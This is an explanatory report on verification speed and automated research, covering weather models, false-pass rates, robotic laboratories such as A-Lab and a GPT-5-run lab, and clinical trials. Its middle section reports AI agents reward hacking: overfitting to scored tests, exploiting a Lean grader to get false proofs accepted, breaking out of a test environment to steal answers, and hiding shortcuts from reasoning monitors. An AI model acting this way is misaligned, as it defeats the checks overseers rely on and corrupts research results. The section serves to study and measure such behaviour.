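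Average error is only a proxy for how useful a forecast is. Dan Brown of the hurricane center told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip their tracks" from one run to the next (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Forecasters accept slightly larger errors for steadier predictions, because officials may be deciding whether to evacuate a city. Brown also points out that physics-based models produced the baseline that the AI models trained on, so the fast check depends on decades of slower science.

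### What other fields would need

To copy this, a field would need a long record in a common format. *TCBench* (Gomez, McGraw and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared hurricane benchmark on a worldwide archive of observed storms, so that developers can compare different kinds of model fairly. DeepMind trained on nearly 5,000 storms from the same archive.

It would also need many outcomes that arrive soon after the prediction. Forty years of weather contain more than 58,000 six-hour intervals, while forty years of harvests at one farm give only forty yields. Large earthquakes are even rarer, so a forecaster could wait decades to find out whether a method works.

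Protein structure prediction came closest to meeting these conditions. Laboratories have deposited measured structures in a shared database since 1971. Since 1994, participants in a regular contest called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the database and won the 2020 contest by a wide margin.

Researchers can answer only some questions from recorded data, even when the record is perfect. Hospital records show how patients fared on the treatments their doctors chose, but not how the same patients would have fared on others. Comparing patients who received different treatments can mislead, because doctors often treat sicker patients differently.

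## Passing the check without solving the problem

Almost every check accepts some wrong results, and an agent finds those mistakes sooner when the check is fast. An agent that runs a test every five minutes completes 1,000 of them in three and a half days. If the check accepts one wrong result in 1,000, the agent will find about one such mistake in that time. Running 1,000 five-day assays one after another would take almost 14 years.

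### The share of accepted results that are right

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's attempts are right and the check accepts all of these. It also accepts a share *f* of the wrong attempts, which is its false-pass rate. Of all attempts, *p* are right and pass, and (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and pass. The share of accepted results that are right is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| False-pass rate | Share right if 1 in 100 attempts is right | Share right if 1 in 10,000 is right |
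|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |

Right answers to open research problems are rare, so a check that works well on routine tasks can be nearly useless for research.

The false-pass rate also depends on which wrong answers the agent produces, and search and training both favor whatever passes. Suppose 1 percent of a model's attempts are right, 0.1 percent use a trick that always fools the check, and the rest fail. The false-pass rate is then about 0.1 percent. If training makes passing attempts 100 times as likely relative to failing ones, right answers rise to 48 percent of attempts and tricks to about 5 percent. With the same check, the false-pass rate is now about 9 percent.

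On these problems, 91 percent of accepted results are still right, because training favored right answers and tricks equally. Training makes accepted results less reliable on harder problems if the trick still works there and the model's new skill doesn't. On problems where 1 attempt in 10,000 is right, training cuts the share of accepted results that are right from 9 percent to 0.1 percent.

### Luck, gaps and tampering

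A wrong result can pass by luck even if the check has no flaw. A model that answers 70 percent of all possible questions correctly will typically score within about 2 points of that on a 500-question test. If an agent tries 1,000 equally good variations of the model and their errors are independent, the best will score about 76.6 percent but fall back to 70 percent on new questions. Real variations tend to miss the same questions, so the best score is less inflated, but an agent that keeps reusing one test set will still overfit to it.

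An agent can also exploit luck by varying the number of training runs, as Prime Intellect's early speedrun agents did. If it checks the average after every run and stops when the average is favorable, it gets another chance to pass with each check.

Overfitting can also be deliberate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known flaws in its scoring and raised the target to make it hard to reach. The model tailored its code to the cases used for scoring and did an unusual amount of work outside the measured function.

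That second shortcut is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the score given by a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a larger case, in which agents were proving theorems in Lean. One agent found that the grading software didn't block a command for changing what symbols mean. With that command, it could turn an unproved conjecture into a trivially true statement without changing its text.

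The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly before the exploit got false proofs of the remaining 34 accepted in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected, for example by auditing the false proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to stop the exploit. The gap was in the software around Lean's kernel, not in the kernel itself. Comparing each theorem with a separately written statement, as auditors did for the Riemann hypothesis, is meant to catch this kind of substitution.

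An agent can also tamper with the scoring or steal the answers. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Meta's HackBench is a collection of 169 recorded runs on machine learning research tasks, and it covers altered evaluation code, stolen test data and selective reporting. The agents hacked the reward on their own in 41 of the runs, and researchers inserted the hacks in the other 128 (杨, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, 2026).

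### How often agents cheat

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures this for 20 models on ordinary tasks, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In early December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

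Some models may cheat less because they recognize a test. In one environment built to tempt agents, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls the findings very tentative. On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10 percent, although Gray Swan had found the two equal. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

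### What training teaches about the grader

If training rewards whatever passes, a model might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even when users want something else. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained each on invented documents that described a grader with one preference and users or developers with another. They then observed whose preference each version followed.

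The models often sided with the grader, and later versions did so more, though only on some coding and alignment tasks. Because the researchers changed the model's beliefs directly, they could detect this tendency even when the model never mentioned a grader. But the evidence comes from one run of an old model, and companies normally add safety training before release.

Developers can look for reward hacking by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but penalizing what they find there can backfire. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26 percent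 more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the number the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google found this in an existing run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

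A different penalty had a similar effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which trained several openly available models and consistently saw reward hacking. When training also penalized a model for moving too far from its original version, it still learned to hack, but its reasoning misleadingly described solving the problem.

### How cheating spreads through a team

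Research agents increasingly build on one another's work, so a false pass can spread as easily as a good idea. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade bypassing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent that followed these instructions therefore couldn't get its work accepted.

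In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a file with their teammates' earlier programs, each labeled accepted or rejected according to the visible tests. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. One reason may be that a rejected program still shows a method that passes the faulty test. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. Among agents who received the warning, 20 percent cheated when the record did not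 label the cheat, and 82 percent cheated when the record labeled it accepted.

The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Starting a new agent may therefore be an easy safeguard, at least when the notes don't include the trick.

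These experiments show that cheating can spread, but not how often it spreads in real research. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task had the same kind of faulty test, and about 80 percent of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Repairs and their costs

Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An agent can't tailor its code to inputs it hasn't seen, but it also can't learn from a hidden test's error message, so honest mistakes take longer to fix. Every verdict on a submission reveals a little about the tests, and people have to write new tests as the old ones leak or agents find their flaws. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its test suite and updated 53 in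 a single revision. These tasks were generally confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored.

Held-out data protects against luck because the agent chooses a winner on one set of questions and the researcher measures it on another that the agent has never used. But splitting 1,000 questions into two equal sets makes the random error on each about 41 percent larger than on the full 1,000. The second set also has to stay out of the search, because an agent that uses the result to choose its next step and then returns to the same questions can overfit to those too.

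Another repair is independent reimplementation, in which someone rewrites the program from its description and tests the new version. This can expose tampering and coding mistakes in the original. Suppose 1 attempt in 100 is right and each version passes 5 percent of wrong ideas. With one version, 17 percent of accepted results are right. If the two versions' errors are independent, only 0.25 percent of wrong ideas pass both, and the share of accepted results that are right rises to 80 percent. If half of the wrong ideas that pass the first version also pass the second, the share rises only to 29 percent. Using the same model and test data for both versions saves money but makes shared errors more likely.

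A stricter specification may also reject some right answers. Suppose that, in the same example, it lowers the false-pass rate from 5 to 0.1 percent but rejects half of the right answers. The share of accepted results that are right still rises from 17 to 83 percent, though the agent needs twice as many attempts for each success. This is worthwhile when an attempt takes five minutes, but when each attempt is a five-day assay, the extra attempts may take more resources than following up the false passes.

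Human audit can catch problems that nobody anticipated, but it is slow. The median run in HackBench has more than a million characters, which would take about 11 hours to read at an ordinary pace. If 1 percent of 1,000 attempts are right and the false-pass rate is 5 percent, about 60 attempts pass, and reading all of their records would take about 660 hours. With a false-pass rate of 0.1 percent, about 11 attempts would pass and reading their records would take about 120 hours, so a better automatic check also reduces the time needed for human audit. Auditors can read a random sample instead, but even if all 60 accepted results in a sample are right, up to 5 percent of the rest could plausibly be false.

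AI auditors are faster but miss a lot. In HackBench, they have to find the exact commands with which an agent cheated, typically one among hundreds. 杨 reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100. A score of 65 could mean that a model finds 65 percent of the cheating commands and that 35 percent of the commands it flags are not cheating. All 169 runs contain a hack, so the test doesn't show how often an auditor would flag an agent that hadn't cheated.

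*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat that software can reliably detect, so it doesn't rely on auditors. It can measure how often agents take those opportunities, but not how often they cheat in other ways.

### Which checks are most exposed

| Check | Typical false pass | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | A proof that exploits a bug in the kernel | Several independently written kernels |
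| Unit tests | A program that works only on the tested inputs | Hidden tests or a reference program |
| Benchmark score | A lucky variation, or one tuned to the test set | New data and a scoring program the agent can't edit |
| Simulator | A design that depends on an error in the simulated physics | Trials in the real world |
| Model judge | A convincing account of wrong work | A check that doesn't depend on the account |

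Proof kernels are the hardest checks to exploit because they are small and never need new test data. Most of the risk comes from the statement being proved and the software around the kernel, as the DeepMind case shows.

Unit tests are easier to exploit because they check only some of a program's behavior, and an agent that can read them knows which inputs will be tested. Scores and simulators have an additional weakness because graded results can lead an agent step by step towards a flaw as well as a solution. Even a partial exploit raises the score, whereas a pass-or-fail test gives no credit for an exploit that almost works.

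Model judges are probably the easiest checks to game, because an agent can change the verdict by changing how it describes its work. They also make mistakes even when no agent is gaming them. Ding and colleagues cite a finding by the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

### Can an agent game a physical experiment?

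An agent can't change the laws of chemistry, but it can pass a check because a measurement is misleading. If a drug screen uses light to signal that a compound has attached to its target, a compound that glows by itself will pass without attaching to anything. Repeating the measurement gives the same wrong answer, so the chemist needs a method that doesn't rely on light to discover the mistake. The dispute Ding and colleagues describe over the products of A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, was also about measurement.

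Slow experiments give some protection, because an agent has fewer chances to find a misleading measurement and learn to repeat it. This protection disappears as laboratories speed up. A five-day screen that tests 1,000 compounds at once gives an agent as many chances as running a five-minute software test repeatedly for three and a half days. Slow experiments also delay the repair of misleading measurements, since a laboratory may need months to notice a flaw that would show up in a coding benchmark within days.

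Tampering is harder in a laboratory than on a computer, provided that the agent can't control the instruments' software or edit their records. A laboratory that gives one agent control of the experiment, the measurement and the analysis loses much of that advantage. The rates of cheating measured so far come from software tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent with that much control of a laboratory would misuse it.

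## Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists chemical synthesis, catalysts, new materials and protein engineering among the uses so far. The laboratory can run all night without waiting for a scientist to read the results, but automation does not make cells grow faster.

### Two early robots

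Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University that studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast makes certain enzymes, but not which genes carry the instructions for them. Adam worked in four steps:

1. Software looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and picked the most similar yeast genes as candidates.
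2. A logical model of yeast metabolism predicted which nutrients would affect the growth of yeast without the candidate gene.
3. Robots grew this yeast and ordinary yeast, with and without the nutrient, and measured how cloudy the liquid became, as a proxy for growth.
4. Statistical software compared the growth curves and confirmed or rejected the hypothesis.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12. Biologists verified three of these by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

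Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, or 365,000 a year, but each typically ran for four days. If each experiment depended on the result of the previous one, Adam could complete only about 90 a year.

In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool introduced a robot arm on a wheeled base that moved among ordinary laboratory instruments. It ran 688 experiments in eight days. Ding and colleagues note that it searched a ten-dimensional space of photocatalysts, which are materials that use light to drive a reaction. Testing every combination of just three settings for each of ten variables would take 59,049 experiments, so the robot needed a good method for choosing which ones to run.

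### One turn of the loop in A-Lab

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Its targets are crystals that calculations predict to be stable or nearly stable. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes each step of its loop. The times for computing, drying and handling in this table are rough estimates.

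| Step | What happens in A-Lab | Time | What sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment | Models trained on published recipes propose ingredients and a temperature | Seconds to minutes | Computing |
| Translating it into robot instructions | Software turns the recipe into weights, a furnace program and a list of jobs | Seconds, once people have written the general procedure | Computing |
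| Preparing the materials | Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol for 9 minutes and dry the slurry | An hour or more | Robots and drying |
| Reaction | A furnace heats the samples, holds the temperature for 4 hours and cools | More than 7 hours, plus cooling | Chemistry |
| Measurement | Robots grind the product and scan it with X-rays for 8 minutes | Less than an hour | Robots and the instrument |
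| Interpretation | Neural networks work out which crystals the sample contains | Minutes, or much longer if an expert has to check | Computing and expertise |
| Clean-up | People wash sample holders and refill powders | As stocks run out | People |

Automation shortens most of these steps but not the reaction. For a recipe that needs 1,000 °C, the furnace takes about 2 hours and 20 minutes to reach 300 °C and another 47 minutes to reach full temperature, then stays there for four hours. The furnace heats slowly at first because some phosphate ingredients evaporate if they get hot before they have reacted. In other laboratories, the reaction or growth step takes no time when a robot only mixes dyes, 20 hours for making proteins outside cells, and four days for Adam's yeast.

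Cutting the reaction time can make a synthesis fail. Four hours is a short time to hold a sample at temperature for this kind of chemistry, and slow reactions account for 11 of A-Lab's 17 failures. The team reground some of the failed samples by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more of the target materials.

A-Lab has four furnaces that hold up to eight samples each. It completed 353 experiments in 17 days, or one every 70 minutes on average, although each took more than seven hours. Running samples in parallel helps less when one experiment depends on the result of another. To improve on a failed recipe, A-Lab tests new ingredients 300 °C below the usual temperature to see which intermediate compounds form, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. A full series of four runs takes more than a day.

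Records of past reactions can make some experiments unnecessary. A-Lab's software records every reaction it has observed between two compounds, 88 in all, and skips recipes that would fail in a known way. This can shrink the search by up to 80 percent.

### What A-Lab's X-rays showed

In November 2023, the A-Lab team announced that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then wrote a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

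The dispute was about how to interpret the X-ray scans. The instrument records how strongly a powder scatters X-rays at each angle. Regularly spaced layers of atoms produce peaks at particular angles, so every crystal has a characteristic pattern. A-Lab's software looks for a mixture of crystals whose calculated patterns add up to the measured one. A good match makes a crystal's presence plausible but doesn't prove it, because different crystals can have the same pattern.

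Many of A-Lab's targets differed from known compounds only in how their atoms were arranged. The calculations had placed each element at its own fixed positions, but in real crystals similar atoms often share positions at random. Chemists had already reported disordered versions of many of the targets.

One target was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Tin atoms have 50 electrons and antimony atoms have 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. The predicted crystal therefore has nearly the same X-ray pattern as a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern as a mixture of the known compound and some tin oxide.

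In another case, the X-rays could distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one. For an oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, the predicted ordering should have raised one peak from 33 to 59 percent of the tallest peak's height. The measured peak was far too low for the ordered version, but A-Lab still counted the target as made.

Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 samples that the original paper had classed as full successes, and found four kinds of error:

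- In 24 cases, there was no evidence for the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known.
- In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the data too badly to support any conclusion.
- In 8 cases, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- In 3 cases, A-Lab had identified the compound correctly, but others had already reported it.

Some samples had several of these errors, and only one had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the data from published images, so their interpretations of individual samples are provisional. Their objection about novelty is stronger because it rests mainly on databases of known compounds.

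The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. After reanalyzing the scans by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged 4 inconclusive.

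The critics were therefore right about novelty. The disagreement over identification is partly about definitions, because the corrected paper counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered and the sample contains many byproducts. A-Lab is good evidence that robots can carry out chemical recipes and usually recognize the main product, but not that they can discover materials unaided. The experiments took 17 days, and the correction came 26 months after the paper.

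Adam made a similar mistake. It predicted that a gene codes for an enzyme called glutaminase, and the results of experiments with 11 nutrients matched this prediction. But the gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth curves. Adam's model left out this kind of regulation, so the software couldn't generate this alternative explanation. Repeating the experiment would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

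*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that physical experiments can still be misinterpreted, and calls for novelty checks and independent replication. A chemist could also measure the elemental composition of A-Lab's samples or examine them under an electron microscope. Each extra measurement makes a false pass less likely but lengthens the cycle.

### Language models in the laboratory

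The largest published experiment run by a language model was on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost per gram of a fluorescent protein, whose glow shows how much of it a reaction has produced.

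GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, each plate testing 78 mixtures four times. A program rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots dispensed the liquids, kept the plates at 30 °C for about 20 hours and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures, 29,527 of them in six main rounds. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the $698 for the best published method. It also yielded 27 percent more protein per liter.

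GPT-5 was only partly responsible for this result. After the third round, people switched to a different DNA design, improved the preparation of the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous best method. A large improvement followed, but because people made all these changes at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Most of the saving per liter came from using less cell extract and DNA, whose amounts the standard procedure fixed and GPT-5 didn't vary. By the published figures, a liter of the mixture became about $390 cheaper, but cheaper reagents account for only about $65 of this. The comparison also relies on the earlier team's published numbers rather than a side-by-side test.

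In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, rated the designs before the team chose which ones to run. Some of the best mixtures came from highly rated designs and others from low-rated ones, and results kept improving after the team stopped using the ratings. This is further evidence that a model's judgment is a weak substitute for an experiment.

Google has tested agents that design molecules, run experiments on a liquid-handling robot and use the results to change the next design. The Chinese news report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (科学网, 2026) describes the software, called VERID. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the amount of liquid in each well, and checks every instruction for collisions or empty containers before the robot moves. In a search for molecules that recognize the protein myoglobin, the system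 appeared to have found better ones, but control experiments showed that they didn't recognize the target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls it a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs and supervise the robot.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, Adam's successor. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that the system identified questions about yeast biology, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and updated its knowledge. Adam's hypotheses all linked genes to enzymes, so the language models probably widen the choice of questions.

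### Other ways to lose a cycle

Physical experiments can give different results even when the instructions are identical. In GPT-5's first round, the yields of identical mixtures on some plates had a standard deviation of more than 40 percent of their average. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock liquids so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and replaced an ingredient that tended to form solids. The typical figure then fell to 17 percent. The number of repeats needed for a given precision grows with the square of the variation, so a drop from 40 to 17 percent reduces the repeats by a factor of about 5.5.

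The container also affects the result, so a miniature test is only a proxy for a larger one. The mixture that cost $422 per gram yielded 3.04 grams per liter in 2-milliliter tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached it in the wells. Of the six best mixtures, the one with the highest yield in the wells had the second-lowest yield in tubes, but the six yields in tubes differed by about as much as the measurement error, so their ranking is uncertain.

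Scheduling can introduce differences between plates too. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Others got six hours with shaking, depending on which machine was free. An agent that doesn't have this information may attribute the effect of a longer incubation to a reagent.

Contamination is a particular risk in long experiments because a few bacteria can take over a cell culture. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* highlights a robotic system that handled human eye cells for long periods without contamination while it searched for better growing conditions.

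Much laboratory skill never appears in a written protocol. An experienced chemist may notice that a powder looks damp or a liquid has gone cloudy, but a robot without the right sensor continues the experiment. Ding and colleagues cite critics who say today's agents aren't ready for autonomous discovery, partly because they lack this practical knowledge. At Ginkgo, people wrote all the robot procedures and tested by hand which liquids the machines could dispense.

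Robots also break down. A-Lab's stations had an average fault rate of about 3.9 percent over a year and a half, and people could usually fix one station while the others kept working. The title of Sisson (2026) describes how some laboratories run around the clock: *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

Supplies limit what an agent can try. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new reagents, but those that Ginkgo could buy took one or two rounds to arrive, and most of the enzymes it suggested weren't for sale. By contrast, a coding agent can usually install a missing software library in seconds.

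Some tests use up the sample. To measure the protein, Ginkgo's robots diluted each 20-microliter reaction with 60 microliters of salt solution, so nobody could continue that reaction or test it under other conditions. Adam measured yeast growth with light, which left the yeast alive, so the robot could record a whole growth curve from one sample.

### Choosing the next experiment

When experiments are slow, a good choice of experiment matters more than a quick one. The standard method in self-driving laboratories is Bayesian optimization. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the results so far to predict the outcome μ of each untested experiment, along with a standard deviation σ that shows how uncertain the prediction is. A rule then picks the experiment that promises most. One common rule is to maximize the expected improvement over the best result so far, *b*:

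expected improvement = (μ − *b*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ

Here φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 50. One recipe has a predicted yield of 52 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a predicted yield of 48 with a standard deviation of 8. Their expected improvements are 2.01 and 2.29, so the rule picks the second recipe. It will probably yield less than the current best, but it could yield much more.

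Using software to choose experiments can save a lot of work. The same review describes a laboratory that used Bayesian optimization to improve an enzyme test after trying only 7 percent of the possible combinations. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* reports that Adam's software also considered cost when choosing experiments, in order to find all the genes as cheaply as possible.

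A language-model agent can choose experiments by reasoning and by writing its own statistical programs. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared such an agent with Bayesian optimization on the same robot. The robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water and measured how much light the mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Each method had 48 attempts to match each target mixture within the instrument's error. The agent ran on Claude Opus 5, which was not told that the task involved colors.

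| Target | Attempts with Bayesian optimization | Attempts with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 |

The agent needed fewer attempts each time, but part of its lead came from how the two methods started. Bayesian optimization began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent began with five: an equal mixture of all four liquids and each liquid on its own. The agent led by 11 attempts on targets 1 and 2, so a shorter random start might have removed much of that lead, though the difference in starts wouldn't explain the failure on target 3. Each method had only one run per target, which is too few to establish which is better in general.

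Near the end of each run, once the agent had concluded that the remaining error was noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading, which improves the best score without improving the mixture.

The experiment also showed that matching measurements can miss a visible difference. For target 2, the two methods produced visibly different colors, but both passed the robot's check because their absorbances were similar at the three measured wavelengths.

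The agent took 19 seconds on average to choose the next mixture and the Bayesian method took 16, while the physical steps took about 4.5 minutes. Making the agent's decisions instant would speed up its loop by only about 7 percent. Needing 11 fewer attempts saved less than an hour in this laboratory, but it would save 55 days if each attempt were a five-day assay.

Language models may have a larger advantage when they know what they are working on. Bayesian optimization can only adjust the variables that people give it, whereas GPT-5 could suggest new ingredients. Before it had seen the paper on the previous best method, it proposed several of the cheaper ingredients that had made that method possible. Prior knowledge also helped in A-Lab, where recipes based on published chemistry produced 30 of the 36 confirmed targets. The active-learning algorithm, which learned from earlier attempts,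 improved the yield of nine targets, including six for which those recipes had produced nothing.

### Throughput and cycle time

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that much of life science is limited by how quickly scientists can iterate on experiments, and that autonomous laboratories remove this limit. Ginkgo's schedule suggests that rounds could be much shorter. Six rounds took six months, although the reaction in each round took only 20 hours. The last three rounds took about three weeks each. If a laboratory could complete a round in two days, six rounds would take 12 days.

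Using smaller samples can also shorten some physical steps. Heat and dissolved substances spread through a sample in a time proportional to the square of its thickness, so a sample one tenth as thick can heat through 100 times as fast. A laboratory can also make more small samples from the same amount of material. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes an automated line that could make and test an estimated 216 thin-film electronic devices in a working day.

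But most of these gains are in throughput, the number of experiments completed per day. Ginkgo's six rounds averaged almost 5,000 mixtures each, yet GPT-5 had only five chances to learn from one main round before designing the next. Ten times as many robots could test 50,000 mixtures in a round, but they wouldn't shorten the 20-hour reaction.

Robots are also less flexible than software. A coding agent can switch from a database to a web page in seconds, but A-Lab can't use its furnaces to grow yeast. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that a laboratory can be highly integrated but limited to a narrow range of mechanical operations. A new kind of experiment may need new instruments, which people have to install and test before the first cycle begins.

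The evidence so far suggests that automation will cut cycle times a great deal where queues, manual work and deliveries cause most of the delay, and very little where growth or a slow reaction does. The usual headline figure, experiments per day, can't separate these cases. Four other measurements would:

| Measurement | If automation is closing the gap | If it mainly raises throughput |
|---|---|---|
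| Time from one proposal to the next that uses its result | Falls to little more than the reaction time | Hardly changes while experiments per day rise |
| Best result from a few large rounds and from many small ones, with the same total number of experiments | About equal | Much better with many small rounds |
| Share of accepted results that a second method or laboratory confirms | Stays high as output grows | Falls, or confirmation becomes the slowest step |
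| Human hours per confirmed result | Fall steadily | Shift from handling samples to repairs and interpretation |

A laboratory like Ginkgo's could compare large and small rounds by running 600 experiments as six rounds of 100 and another 600 as 60 rounds of ten. If the large rounds did as well, running robots in parallel could eliminate most of the waiting. If the small rounds did much better, the time each reaction takes would limit the speed of research, however many robots the laboratory bought.

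## Clinical trials and studies of people

Each reaction at Ginkgo took 20 hours. Researchers testing a drug against heart attacks have to wait for patients to have heart attacks, and robots can't shorten that wait.

### Why trials take years

An ethics committee has to approve a trial before it starts. Hospitals then look for people who have the right condition and agree to take part. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) puts enrollment time at 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. If the treatment lasts a year, the trial can't end until a year after the last patient joins.

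The outcomes that matter most are often rare. Suppose 2 percent of patients die each year and a new drug cuts this to 1.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a one-year trial needs about 10,800 patients per arm, and a five-year trial needs about 2,200. A company can therefore shorten the trial by recruiting more patients, unless the benefit or harm takes five years to appear.

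Trials can be fast when outcomes occur quickly. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years for medicines registered in Europe, but only eight months for the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. Infections were so common in 2020 that a large trial could collect enough cases within months.

Developers also can't give an untested drug to thousands of people at once, so they normally work through three phases in order. The lengths in this table are rough ranges. The pass rates, for 2014 to 2023, come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

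| Stage | Main question | Usual length | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe, and how does the body handle it? | Several months to a year | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Several months to two years | 28% |
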